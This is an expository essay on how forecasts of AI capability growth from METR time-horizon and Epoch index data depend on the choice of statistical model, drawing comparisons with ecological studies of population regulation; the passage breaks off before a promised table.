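# How far conclusions about AI trends depend on the choice of statistical model

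## What a fitted trend claims, and what it means for the claim to depend on the model

Researchers fit curves to several years of measurements to estimate how fast AI systems are improving and when they will reach some future level. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system fails it more than half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) interpreted METR's series as exponential growth. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that growth had become faster than a single exponential allows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve and put its turning point, after which each month adds less than the month before, in June 2025.

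These analysts used successive versions of the series, but the newer data points do not fully explain their disagreement. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves of different shapes to a single version and found that they fit about equally well.

### A curve and its parameters

A time series is a list of measurements with dates attached. When the quantity grows by multiplication, as money does at compound interest, analysts usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 minute to 2 minutes then takes up as much of the axis as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. If *h* is the quantity and *t* the date in years, the line is

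log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt*

Each unit on the left is one doubling, so *b* is the number of doublings per year and 1/*b* is the doubling time in years. METR puts the long-run doubling time of its own series at 196 days, which makes *b* about 1.86, or growth by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year.

This formula is a statistical model, and *a* and *b* are its parameters. AI researchers also call language models "models", but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the word only for the statistical kind. Estimating the parameters means taking the formula as given and finding the values that bring it closest to the points. The estimate comes with an interval. For example, Moss estimated the doubling time for METR's more recent data at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months.

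Choosing the model's structure is an earlier step, and a different sort of decision. Should the line be straight at all? One extra term lets it bend:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*²

The doubling time at date *t* is now 1/(*b* + 2*ct*). If *c* is above zero, the doubling time shrinks and growth is superexponential. The straight line is the special case in which the analyst sets *c* to zero before looking at the data, and Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months holds only in that case. The interval does not account for the possibility that the line is the wrong shape, and more data would narrow it even if the shape were wrong.

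A model's structure also includes its assumptions about the scatter around the curve. One model may treat each AI system's distance from the curve as independent of the others, while another may assume that if one system is above the curve, the next is likely to be above it too. The two models can imply quite different uncertainty about the future even when they fit the same curve to past data.

### The series in question

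METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. It times skilled people on a suite of tasks, 228 in the current version, mostly in software engineering. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the system's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses one half. It is about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The time the AI system itself takes is not part of the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian point out that each dot on METR's chart is a statistical estimate, unlike a reading of carbon dioxide in the air, so one statistical model produces the dots and a second fits the trend through them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current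 tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. The scale's zero point is set by convention, so it is meaningless to ask when the ECI will double. A steady gain of a given number of points per year is meaningful, but only relative to the scale set by the item response model.

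Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, often more than twenty digits long. Analysts frequently have to estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run, because developers do not always publish it. It is still a physical count with a true zero, so a doubling means twice as many operations.

People extrapolate loss as a function of compute much as they extrapolate a time series. Loss measures how badly an AI system predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law relates loss to compute *C* by a formula such as *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where *E* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *A* and α set how quickly the loss approaches it. Nobody can rerun a past year, but researchers control compute, so anyone with the budget can train another AI system at a chosen *C* and measure its loss.

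### Four kinds of conclusion

People draw at least four kinds of conclusion from a fitted trend: its rate over the observed period, a forecast some months ahead, its shape, and the date it will reach some distant level. We have no reason to expect them all to depend equally on the model.

The average rate over the observed period depends least on the choice of model, because estimating it requires no extrapolation. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and joined the new estimates to the old ones for the earliest AI systems, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, although the horizons changed a great deal. The rate does depend on the period chosen. Doubling times of seven months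 since 2019 and 4.3 months over the more recent systems are both correct averages for their periods.

Forecasts a few months ahead extend the curve only slightly, so rival curves differ little. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau, yet their main model and METR's exponential gave similar horizons until about July 2026, more than seven months after the newest AI system in their data. Forecasts that agree can still be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Over a few months, measurement noise can easily matter more than the choice of curve.

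A claim about shape is a claim that growth is steady, speeding up or slowing down. It concerns the model's structure, such as whether *c* is zero or whether a ceiling exists, so an analyst who fits only straight lines cannot discover a bend. The shape also depends on the scale. A straight line for the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth in hours, but a straight line in ECI points does not imply exponential growth.

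A fitted trend can also be used to predict when AI systems will reach a distant level. Moss asked when they would reach a time horizon of 125 years of human work. The straight line gave an average date of July 2032 (95% interval June 2031 to October 2033), and the quadratic gave December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032). Under a curve with a ceiling, AI systems almost never reached that level.

### How models compete

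Closeness to the existing data is an imperfect guide for choosing between models. A model with more parameters can nearly always get closer, because it can fit random variation as well as the trend. Closeness also depends on the units in which errors are measured. Measuring errors in hours gives nearly all the weight to the newest AI systems, whose horizons are longest, whereas measuring them in the logarithm of hours counts a 20% miss the same in 2020 and 2025. Ge and colleagues compared an S-curve fitted by errors in hours with a METR line fitted by errors in logarithms, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

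Penalties for complexity address the first weakness. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a fixed penalty per parameter, while the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rises with the logarithm of the sample size. Johnson (2024) explains the difference in *Weak signals, strong debates*, an ecological study that fitted 26 models to records of animal populations. An additional parameter improves the AIC if it raises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, by more than 1. For BIC the threshold is half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, about 1.35 for the fifteen frontier systems that Ge and colleagues used. If the bent curve's extra parameter raised the log-likelihood by 1.2, AIC would therefore select the bent curve and BIC the straight line, although both are respectable criteria.

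Predicting held-out data is a more direct test. The analyst hides some observations, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden ones. One common score is the expected log predictive density, or ELPD, which is higher when the model gave high probability to the values that were observed. Moss estimated it by leaving out one observation at a time, and the four shapes scored within about six points of each other, too small a difference to rank them.

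A score on held-out data measures only how well a model makes the kind of prediction that the test imitates. Nguyen and Fithian hold out whole families of tasks, so their scores compare how well models estimate time horizons. Those models don't use release dates. Leaving out single observations tests how well a curve fills gaps between data points. Epoch AI's test is the closest to real forecasting. It fits eight curves to the data up to a date, scores them on later data, mainly from the following six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. Even this test provides little evidence about how well the curves would predict 2032. Several of the accelerating curves scored well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

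Models that score equally well on the data can give very different forecasts. Suppose that a straight line and a quadratic, both on the logarithmic scale, never lie more than a fifth of a doubling apart over two years of data. The time horizons they give then differ by at most 15%. That difference is too small to detect in a single AI system whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and hard to detect even with a dozen or two systems. Two years after the data end, the gap between the curves can be 17 times that maximum, or 3.4 doublings, which is a factor of about ten. After four years it can be 49 times the maximum, and the forecasts then differ by a factor of nearly 900.

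A ceiling is even harder to detect. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, falls below the exponential it started from by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon therefore looks nearly the same whether growth will stop at 120 hours or never. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic, because with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This seems a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Ge and colleagues themselves say that the data alone cannot rule out either reading.

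### When a conclusion depends on the model

Model dependence is how much a conclusion changes when one defensible model structure is replaced with another on the same data. A conclusion depends *mainly* on the model when estimates from defensible models differ by more than the uncertainty within each, and the data are insufficient for choosing among the models.

A conclusion depends on the model only when the models disagree and none fits the data clearly better. For example, METR could set aside a model in which the time horizon grows by the same number of minutes every month, because an exponential fitted the systems from 2019 to March 2025 much better. If every model gives much the same wide interval, the problem is scarce or noisy data, and more data of the same kind would help. Models can also agree and still be wrong, because the measurements they are all fitted to may be flawed. ErnestScribbler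 could not check whether METR's stronger engineers had taken the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might shift under every curve.

Moss's dates for the 125-year level illustrate the test. The average dates from the straight line and the quadratic are 31 months apart, and their intervals, about 28 and 44 months wide, overlap. With only those two models, the case is borderline. The conclusion clearly depends on the model once the curve with a ceiling is included, because under that curve the level is almost never reached.

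Whether a conclusion depends on the model therefore depends on which models count as defensible. Moss calls the quadratic somewhat arbitrary and had no particular reason for including the ceiling. Ge and colleagues do give a reason for a ceiling, arguing that training AI systems to reason step by step gave a boost that will run out unless another breakthrough follows. A reasonable standard is that a model should fit the observed data about as well as its rivals and have some argument from outside the data for its shape. A looser standard would let an analyst make any conclusion look fragile by adding an absurd curve, and a stricter one would let them make it look solid by excluding a curve that contradicts it. Johnson faced the same problem with animal populations and found that both parts of the standard were met for their long-run return to typical numbers, but not for their year-to-year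 response to crowding.

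## What ecologists found about population regulation

Ecologists have argued since the 1930s about how strongly animal populations are regulated. A. J. Nicholson maintained that crowding keeps populations within bounds, because birth rates fall or death rates rise when animals are numerous. In 1954 Andrewartha and Birch countered with a study of thrips, tiny insects they counted on a rose hedge. Temperature and rainfall explained almost 80% of the year-to-year variation in peak numbers, so crowding seemed to explain little of it.

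Ziebarth, Abbott and Ives (2010), in *Weak population regulation in ecological time series*, showed that the two positions are compatible. If a population returns to its typical size within a year of any disturbance, last year's numbers do not help predict this year's, and only the weather is left to cause variation. The thrips data were therefore a sign of strong regulation, although Andrewartha and Birch took them as a reason to play down density.

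Part of the trouble was that ecologists used "density dependence" and "population regulation" interchangeably, whereas Johnson separates them. Density dependence is the immediate effect of a population's size on its growth rate per individual, such as how much an unusually large number of deer this year slows growth before next year's count. Population regulation is the long-run rate at which a population returns to its typical range after a disturbance. The two can differ because a strong response to crowding can also make a population overshoot and cycle. Johnson estimated both for the same populations with the same models, and only the estimates of regulation depended heavily on the choice of model.

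### The populations and the models

The data come from the Global Population Dynamics Database, a collection of almost 5,000 time series. Johnson kept the annual series that spanned at least 25 years and had few gaps. That left 1,020 series, with a median length of 38 observations and a maximum of 157. Mammals make up 44% of them, insects 22%, birds 18% and fish 14%.

Let *x*ₜ be the logarithm of a population's size in year *t*. Johnson's basic model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each value from earlier values of the same series:

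*x*ₜ = *m* + ρ₁(*x*ₜ₋₁ − *m*) + ρ₂(*x*ₜ₋₂ − *m*) + … + εₜ

Here *m* is the population's typical level, so each bracket is the deviation from that level in an earlier year. The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the weights on the deviations one and two years earlier, and εₜ is the year's random shock, such as a hard winter. If the formula included only the previous year and ρ₁ were 0.6, a population at twice its typical size would on average fall to about 1.5 times its typical size a year later.

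Each past year in the formula is a lag. Extra lags can stand in for things that nobody counted, such as predators, competitors or the mix of ages in the population. Johnson used one to four lags, both in the basic model and with each of five additions:

- a moving-average term, which carries part of last year's shock over into this year;
- a linear trend, which lets the typical level rise or fall steadily;
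- fat-tailed noise, which allows for an occasional crash or mass arrival;
- changing variance, which lets calm and volatile periods alternate;
- observation error, which separates mistakes in counting from real changes in numbers.

Six structures with four choices of lag make 24 models. Johnson's text gives the total as 26, but an appendix table refers to 24 and the description includes no others, so 26 is probably a mistake.

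### Measuring the long run and the short run

The dominant eigenvalue, λ, determines the long-run rate of return. With two lags, it is the solution of λ² = ρ₁λ + ρ₂ with the larger absolute value, and each additional lag raises the degree of the equation by one. After the first few years, a deviation shrinks by the factor |λ| each year. Johnson defines the strength of regulation as 1 − |λ|, which is 0 for a population that never returns and 1 for one that returns at once.

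A deviation's half-life is the number of years *T* it takes to shrink by half. Setting |λ|ᵀ = 0.5 gives *T* = ln 0.5 / ln |λ|. The half-life is one year for |λ| = 0.5 and about 6.6 years (0.693/0.105) for |λ| = 0.9. Johnson counts a population as strongly regulated if |λ| is below 0.5 and as weakly regulated if it is above 0.9.

Johnson introduces the effective autoregressive parameter, ρ\*, to measure density dependence. It is the average ratio of one year's deviation to the previous year's, and the strength of density dependence is 1 − |ρ\*|. The thresholds for strong and weak are the same.

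λ and ρ\* are the same number in a model with one lag, but they differ once there are two. For example, in both a one-lag model with ρ₁ = 0.6 and a two-lag model with ρ₁ = 0.42 and ρ₂ = 0.3, a deviation shrinks on average to 60% of its size within a year, so density dependence is equally strong. But λ is 0.6 in the first and about 0.80 in the second. After ten years, less than 1% of the deviation remains on average in the one-lag model and about 9% in the two-lag model. To tell which long-run rate is right, an ecologist would need to detect that small remainder among the effects of ten years of new shocks.

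### What changed with the model and what did not

The share of populations that are weakly regulated ranges from about 12%, in a model with one lag and a linear trend, to about 50%, in a model with four lags. The share that are strongly regulated, meaning that they shed half of any disturbance within a year, varies even more, from 1% to 45%. Weighting the models by how well they fit narrows this range only to between 1% and 30%. Two ecologists could therefore use the same data and reasonable models, yet disagree about whether strong regulation is common or almost absent.

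Estimates of density dependence changed much less. Between 12% and 25% of populations show weak density dependence, and between 30% and 40% show strong dependence. By this measure, the half-life of a disturbance has a median of about two years and a mean of about three, and it ranges from 0.7 to 4.2 years for the middle half of populations. Larger animals tend to show weaker density dependence, which makes biological sense because they mature later and have fewer young.

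Using a 63-year series for the American black bear, Johnson started each fitted model one standard deviation above the bears' typical level and let it run without further shocks. The models gave similar values for the first year and then diverged, with those that had more lags returning to the typical level more slowly. Competing curves for AI time horizons diverge in the same way.

Most pairs of models did not differ significantly in ELPD, the score for predicting held-out data, so the data gave little basis for choosing among them. Models with fat-tailed noise tended to score better, but the models disagreed about regulation mostly because they used different numbers of lags. The disagreement remained when Johnson kept only the 173 series that span at least 60 years, and again with only 183 high-quality counts.

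In Johnson's appendix, differences between models account for 17% of the variance in all the estimates of |λ|, differences between populations for 49%, and uncertainty about each population within a model for 34%. For ρ\*, differences between models account for 1%. So the choice of model is not the main reason why one population's estimate differs from another's. It matters so much for the percentages above because uncertainty about individual populations largely averages out over 1,020 of them, while a bias that a model applies to every population does not.

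Two versions of the abstract differ on how much conclusions about regulation depend on the model. Johnson describes them as "almost entirely dependent on model structure" in one and "heavily dependent on model choice" in the other. The stronger wording suits a claim about what share of all populations is strongly regulated, while the milder wording is fairer to claims about a single population. The paper dates from December 2024, and two years later it appears to have no journal version or published reply.

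### Why earlier studies reached opposite verdicts

Earlier studies had disagreed widely, often despite using overlapping data. *Strength of evidence for density dependence in abundance time series* (Brook and Bradshaw, 2006) compared five models on one series for each of 1,198 species. In two of the models, growth does not depend on density: a random walk, in which numbers drift with no tendency to return to a particular level, and exponential growth. The other three include density dependence in different forms. Brook and Bradshaw converted each model's AIC score into a share of the total support, and the density-dependent models together received 74.7%. When the random walk was left out, their share rose to 92.2%.

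These percentages are shares of statistical support, although Johnson cites the 92% as a share of populations. When Brook and Bradshaw counted species, the result depended on the method. Cross-validation favoured a density-dependent model for 93.9% of species, and BIC did so for 66.2%. Three classical hypothesis tests, which reject the absence of density dependence only when the data strongly contradict it, detected density dependence in 32.6% to 49.8% of species.

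None of these analyses allowed for errors in the counts. Lebreton and Gimenez explain in *Detecting and Estimating Density Dependence in Wildlife Populations* (2012) that if observers count too many animals this year, next year's count will probably be lower even if the population has not changed, and the drop will look like an effect of crowding. In their simulations of populations without density dependence, the apparent density dependence grew steadily with the size of the counting error. They report that Knape and de Valpine reanalysed Brook and Bradshaw's data in 2012 with models that include such errors and found significant density dependence in only 16% of cases.

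Thibaut and Connolly (2019), in *Hierarchical modeling strengthens evidence for density dependence in observational time series*, also allowed for counting errors. When they tested each series on its own, they found very little evidence of density dependence. They then fitted a hierarchical model, which assumes the populations are similar and uses data from all of them to estimate the effect in each. This gave very strong evidence of density dependence, even though the estimated effect in individual populations tended to be weaker than before. Johnson's hierarchical version of the one-lag model hardly altered the distribution of estimates across populations.

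The largest study, *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation* (Gebreyohannes and Houlahan, 2024), compared models by how well they predicted population size one year beyond the data used to fit them. It covered more than 16,000 series from 14 datasets. In 13 datasets, models without density dependence gave the best forecast more often than models with it, and no density-dependent model did significantly better than both models without it in any dataset. Gebreyohannes and Houlahan caution that they tried only two simple forms of density dependence. Another reason for caution is that the most successful model without density dependence predicted the average of recent years, often one to five of them. An average over several years implies a fall after an unusually high count, which a density-dependent model would also predict.

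Ziebarth and colleagues had estimated the strength of regulation directly. For each series, they fitted models with one to three lags and up to two moving-average terms, then chose the best using a version of AIC for small samples. By the 0.9 threshold that Johnson later used, 42% of 50 long series and 35% of 567 series with at least 20 observations were weakly regulated. Sibly and colleagues had found much stronger regulation in 2007, starting from the same initial collection of data.

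Ziebarth and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with Sibly and colleagues to a filter that had removed many long series, which is not the cause that Johnson emphasises. Sibly and colleagues also used no lags and an estimation method with more bias towards strong regulation. Longer series look less regulated. As length rose from 30 to 60 years, the average |λ| rose from 0.6 to 0.85 and the selected models became more complex. Choosing which records to keep can therefore change the conclusion as much as choosing the model does.

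Several of these studies disagree about density dependence, the quantity that Johnson finds robust. They conflict only partly with Johnson, because they mostly tested whether density dependence exists, while Johnson assumed that it does and estimated its strength. All of Johnson's models require a population to have a stable long-run range, which rules out a pure random walk. Johnson defends this by arguing that hardly any ecologist now doubts that some density dependence exists. Still, the 24 models agree only about the strength of density dependence, given that assumption.

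### How much comes from the priors

Johnson fitted the models by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution stating how plausible each value of a parameter is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. For the coefficients ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, Johnson used a flat prior, which treats every combination that gives a stable population as equally plausible. This prior still favours some values of λ over others. A model with more lags has more components that can fade slowly, and λ describes the slowest, so a random combination of four coefficients usually produces a slow component.

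The table gives Johnson's averages across populations for the basic models. Posterior contraction measures how much the data narrowed a distribution, and is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance. A value of 1 means the data fixed the quantity exactly, and 0 means they did not narrow the distribution at all. The paper prints the ratio inverted, as prior to posterior variance, but that would give negative values for distributions that became narrower, and the values it reports for them are positive.

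| | 1 lag | 2 lags | 3 lags | 4 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of λ, prior mean | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Size of λ, posterior mean | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Size of λ, contraction | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| ρ\*, prior mean | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| ρ\*, posterior mean | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ρ\*, contraction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In the four-lag model, the prior mean of λ is already beyond the threshold for weak regulation, and the posterior distribution is as wide as the prior. Much of the headline figure of 50% must therefore come from the prior. The average λ in the one-lag and four-lag models differed by 0.40 before the data were included and by 0.24 afterwards, so the data closed less than half of the gap.

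The table suggests that the four models agree on density dependence because of the data, not because they start from similar priors. Every model starts with an average ρ\* near 0.5, and in each one the data moved that average to 0.63 or 0.64 and removed at least two thirds of the prior variance.

The priors don't explain the whole disagreement about regulation. Johnson also fitted autoregressive and moving-average models by restricted maximum likelihood, which uses no priors, and large differences between the models remained. This is probably because estimation error has a similar effect to a flat prior, since estimating more coefficients gives noise more chances to look like a slow return. A prior that pulled the weights on older years towards zero would bring the models closer together, but that agreement would come from the analyst's assumption, which the analyst would have to defend on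 ecological grounds.

### Whether all the models deserve equal standing

The widest ranges come from applying a single model to all 1,020 populations, which few ecologists would do. Field voles in Kielder Forest in England go through cycles of three to four years. A one-lag model cannot produce a cycle longer than two years, so it is not defensible for these voles, however simple it is. For many other populations, there is no particular reason to use four lags. Johnson notes that ecosystems are complex, which favours more lags, but that a few variables describe many of them well.

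A careful analyst would thus face a narrower range for any one population than the spread across all models suggests. Johnson's weighting by fit partly accounts for this, because it weights each model separately for each series. But it also includes a prior that puts half its probability on cases where one model is right for nearly all populations. Those cases are worth considering, but including them helps keep the weighted range as wide as 1% to 30%. Picking the best-scoring model for each series would not solve the problem, because Johnson found in simulations that this procedure is also biased.

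The treatment of counting errors is a more serious weakness, and it affects the half of the result that looks secure. Johnson discarded 13% of the fits because they had not converged properly, and 94% of those were models with observation error. This implies that roughly three quarters of all the observation-error fits were discarded. These are the models most likely to show that density dependence is weaker than it seems. The moving-average models can absorb some counting error, and the high-quality counts gave the same overall picture. The estimates of density dependence may therefore well hold up, but the 24 models are a weaker test of them on this point than their number suggests.

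### What evidence beyond the counts can settle

Besides counting animals, ecologists can change a population's density and observe what happens. These experiments usually detect density dependence. Johnson finds them compelling but warns that journals may favour positive results, and that methods differ too much between studies to estimate the overall strength of the effect.

Ecologists can also follow individual animals and relate their survival, breeding or body weight to crowding. Errors in the counts tend to hide the effect of crowding in these studies, whereas they exaggerate it when the counts are the only data, so Lebreton and Gimenez regard a positive result from individual animals as reliable. *Density-dependent recruitment but not survival drives cyclic dynamics*, a study of the Kielder voles, used 21,884 captures of 10,163 animals to trace the population's cycles to the arrival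 of new voles. Such findings can support a model's structure in a way that counts alone cannot.

Outside knowledge can also constrain a parameter. Lebreton and Gimenez fitted a model to 30 years of surveys of greater snow geese in Quebec. It was hard to tell from the counts whether the geese had fast growth with strong crowding effects or slow growth with weak ones, and the best fit implied that the population could increase by 37.6% a year, which Lebreton and Gimenez considered unrealistic. They then added a prior for the growth rate, drawn from comparisons between species. The estimated coefficient of density dependence fell from 0.021 to 0.012, and its interval, which had run from −0.026 to 0.068, narrowed to between 0.005 and 0.019. Measuring the counting error separately also helps. Knape showed in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* (2008) that density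 dependence becomes identifiable once the size of that error is known.

Estimating density dependence reliably takes long records, even when several kinds of data are combined. In *Estimating the density dependence of stage-specific survival and fecundity*, Le Coeur, Visser and Barraquand simulated great tit populations and combined annual counts with records of captures and breeding. Their estimates of density dependence had little or no bias but low precision, and became reliable only with about 30 years or more of monitoring.

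Regulation is harder still, because it is a property of the whole population over many years. To estimate a long-run rate of return from the survival and breeding of individuals, an ecologist needs a model of how these rates combine, and must again choose its structure. Density effects on the individual rates can also be a poor guide to regulation of the whole population. *Logistic‐growth models measuring density feedback are sensitive to population declines* (Bradshaw and Herrando‐Pérez, 2023) reports that, across 109 bird and mammal populations, the strength of density effects on survival, breeding and similar rates explained less than 10% of the variation in the strength of density effects on overall growth.

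Bradshaw and Herrando‐Pérez then simulated 21 long-lived species with a known effect of crowding on survival. Simple models fitted to the simulated population numbers mostly recovered this effect, except where the population was in long decline. This is encouraging for simple models, but the simulated records covered 40 generations, or 92 to 800 years depending on the species, while half of Johnson's real series have 38 observations or fewer.

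## Why short, noisy series leave the long run open

Series of AI measurements, such as the fifteen frontier systems that Ge and colleagues used, are shorter than almost all of Johnson's animal records. The possible error in a forecast from so few points depends on whether the trend might bend or have a ceiling, and on whether a surprising result shifts all later results too.

### How long a bend takes to show

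For the quadratic, the algebra is easiest if *u* is the date in years, counted from the middle of the series:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bu* + *c*(*u*² − *v*)

Here *v* is the average of *u*² over the data points. Subtracting it does not change the shape of the curve, because *a* can make up the difference. With evenly spaced points, it also keeps the best values of *a* and *b* the same whatever *c* is, so we can study the error in *c* on its own.

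Suppose each point scatters around the curve independently, with standard deviation *s*. The variance of the estimate of *c* is then *s*² divided by the sum of (*u*² − *v*)² over the points. For *n* points spread evenly over *T* years, *u*² averages *T*²/12 and *u*⁴ averages *T*⁴/80. The average of (*u*² − *v*)² is therefore *T*⁴/80 − *T*⁴/144, which equals *T*⁴/180, and so

variance of *c* = 180*s*² / (*nT*⁴)

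Suppose 15 AI systems are released at even intervals over three years, with noise of half a doubling, so that a typical system lies about 40% above the curve or 30% below it. The formula gives a variance of 45/1215, or 0.037, and so a standard error of 0.19 doublings per year squared. The formula is an approximation for large *n*. Adding up the 15 terms exactly, with the first and last systems three years apart, gives a standard error of 0.17.

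An error in *c* shifts the forecast by that error times (*u*² − *v*), where *v* is 0.86 in this example. Half a year after the last system, *u* is 2, so a one-standard-error change in *c* (0.17) shifts the forecast by 0.17 × 3.14 = 0.53 doublings, or a factor of about 1.4. Three years after the last system, *u* is 4.5 and the same change shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so at three years it reaches a factor of nearly 90 above and below the forecast.

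An analyst who sets *c* to zero and fits a straight line to the same points gets a much narrower range. The standard error of the slope is 0.14 doublings per year, and the line's position three years ahead is uncertain by a factor of 1.6.

These data could not reliably detect even a major acceleration. If the doubling time shrank steadily from 7 months to 4.3 months over the three years, growth would speed up from 1.7 to 2.8 doublings per year, and *c* would be 0.18, which is only about one standard error from zero.

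Adding years reduces the standard error far more than adding systems does. Going from 15 to 30 systems in the same three years lowers it from 0.17 to 0.13, while spreading the 30 systems over six years lowers it to 0.03. Analysts can quickly add weaker or older AI systems to a chart, but to lengthen the span they have to either wait or extend it into the past and assume that the early years followed the same curve.

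The example probably understates the uncertainty. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings from measurement alone. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since METR tests successive systems on many of the same tasks. When neighbouring systems share an error, several points in a row can fall above or below the trend, which looks much like a bend. But older systems may have less noise than half a doubling, which would reduce the standard error in proportion.

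### A ceiling leaves almost no mark until late

A logistic curve's shortfall from its exponential follows from its formula. If *E* is the exponential and *M* is the ceiling, the logistic is

*h* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*M*)

The curve reaches a share *h*/*E* = *M*/(*M* + *E*) of the exponential and a share *h*/*M* = *E*/(*M* + *E*) of the ceiling. The two shares add up to 1, so the fraction by which the curve falls short of the exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached.

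If the latest AI system is at a tenth of the ceiling, it falls 10% short of the exponential trend. That is only 0.15 doublings on the logarithmic scale, less than a third of the noise in the example above. Earlier systems fall short by even less. The shortfall is a full doubling at half the ceiling and 3.3 doublings at nine tenths. Growth that still looks exponential at a tenth of the ceiling can reach half of it in 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 20 months at METR's long-run rate.

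In practice the shortfall is harder to see than these figures suggest, because an analyst has to estimate the original exponential from the same points, and a slightly slower exponential absorbs much of the shortfall. If the 15 systems lay exactly on a logistic that began at METR's long-run rate, and the last one had reached half the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential would typically miss them by only 8%. With noise of 40%, the bend would still be smaller than one standard error.

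Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data, varying the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. They published tables of the resulting uncertainty in the ceiling, steepness and midpoint. Their rule of thumb assumes that the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and have a precision better than 10%. AI time horizons are measured far less precisely than that, and whether they cover half the range is what an analyst would want to learn from the fit.

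The caution in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) comes from an enthusiast, who estimates that he fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical series over 22 years. S-curves fitted to AI data have to meet the same conditions as any others.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, though they can count cases every day. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. In their model, people move in and out of confinement, and the curve of infections bends whether or not confinement is strong enough to end the growth. Strong enough confinement makes the number of infected people peak and fall, while weaker confinement only slows growth to a lower exponential rate, which continues until the epidemic runs short of people to infect.

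The model matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Infections peaked around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not prove the forecast wrong. It shows another limit of curve fitting, since no analysis of data up to 29 March could have included a decision that took effect the next day.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with simulated data that contained no noise. They chose a case in which confinement was too weak to produce a peak, and fitted only the growth phase. The possible trajectories still spread widely, and in 3% of them the epidemic was under control. They conclude in their abstract that better data would not solve the problem. This seems slightly too strong, because the fitted model still assumed some noise in the data. The test does show that very small errors are enough to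 make a medium-term forecast unreliable.

They also object to using logistic curves for this purpose. A logistic curve can slow down only by approaching a ceiling, so fitting one to bending data always produces a ceiling. The Spanish curve could have been settling into slower exponential growth instead. If AI time horizons started to bend downwards, they too could be either approaching a ceiling or settling into slower exponential growth, and the two explanations would imply very different levels a few years later.

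### Whether a surprise lasts

Curves describe only the trend. A forecast also depends on what happens to deviations from it. If *y* is the logarithm of the quantity and μ is the average growth per step, the two simplest possibilities are

trend-stationary: *y*ₜ = *a* + μ*t* + *e*ₜ

random walk with drift: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *e*ₜ

In the first model, each shock *e* affects only one observation. In the second, each observation starts from the previous one, so every shock stays in the series permanently. Both models include steady exponential growth at the rate μ, and a chart of either can look like points scattered along a straight line.

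Their forecasts have very different uncertainty. If we knew the trend-stationary line exactly, the variance of a forecast would be *s*² at any distance, because only the shock to the final observation would matter. In the random walk, τ shocks accumulate over τ steps and the variance is *k*²τ, where *k* is the standard deviation of one shock. Analysts also have to estimate the trend. In the trend-stationary model this gives

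*s*²(1 + 1/*n* + *u*²/Σ*u*ᵢ²)

where *u* is again the distance from the middle of the series and the sum runs over the data points. For a random walk estimated from *m* past steps, the variance is

*k*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The table applies both formulas to the 15 systems above, with *s* and *k* each half a doubling. It gives the factor by which a forecast is typically wrong (one standard deviation).

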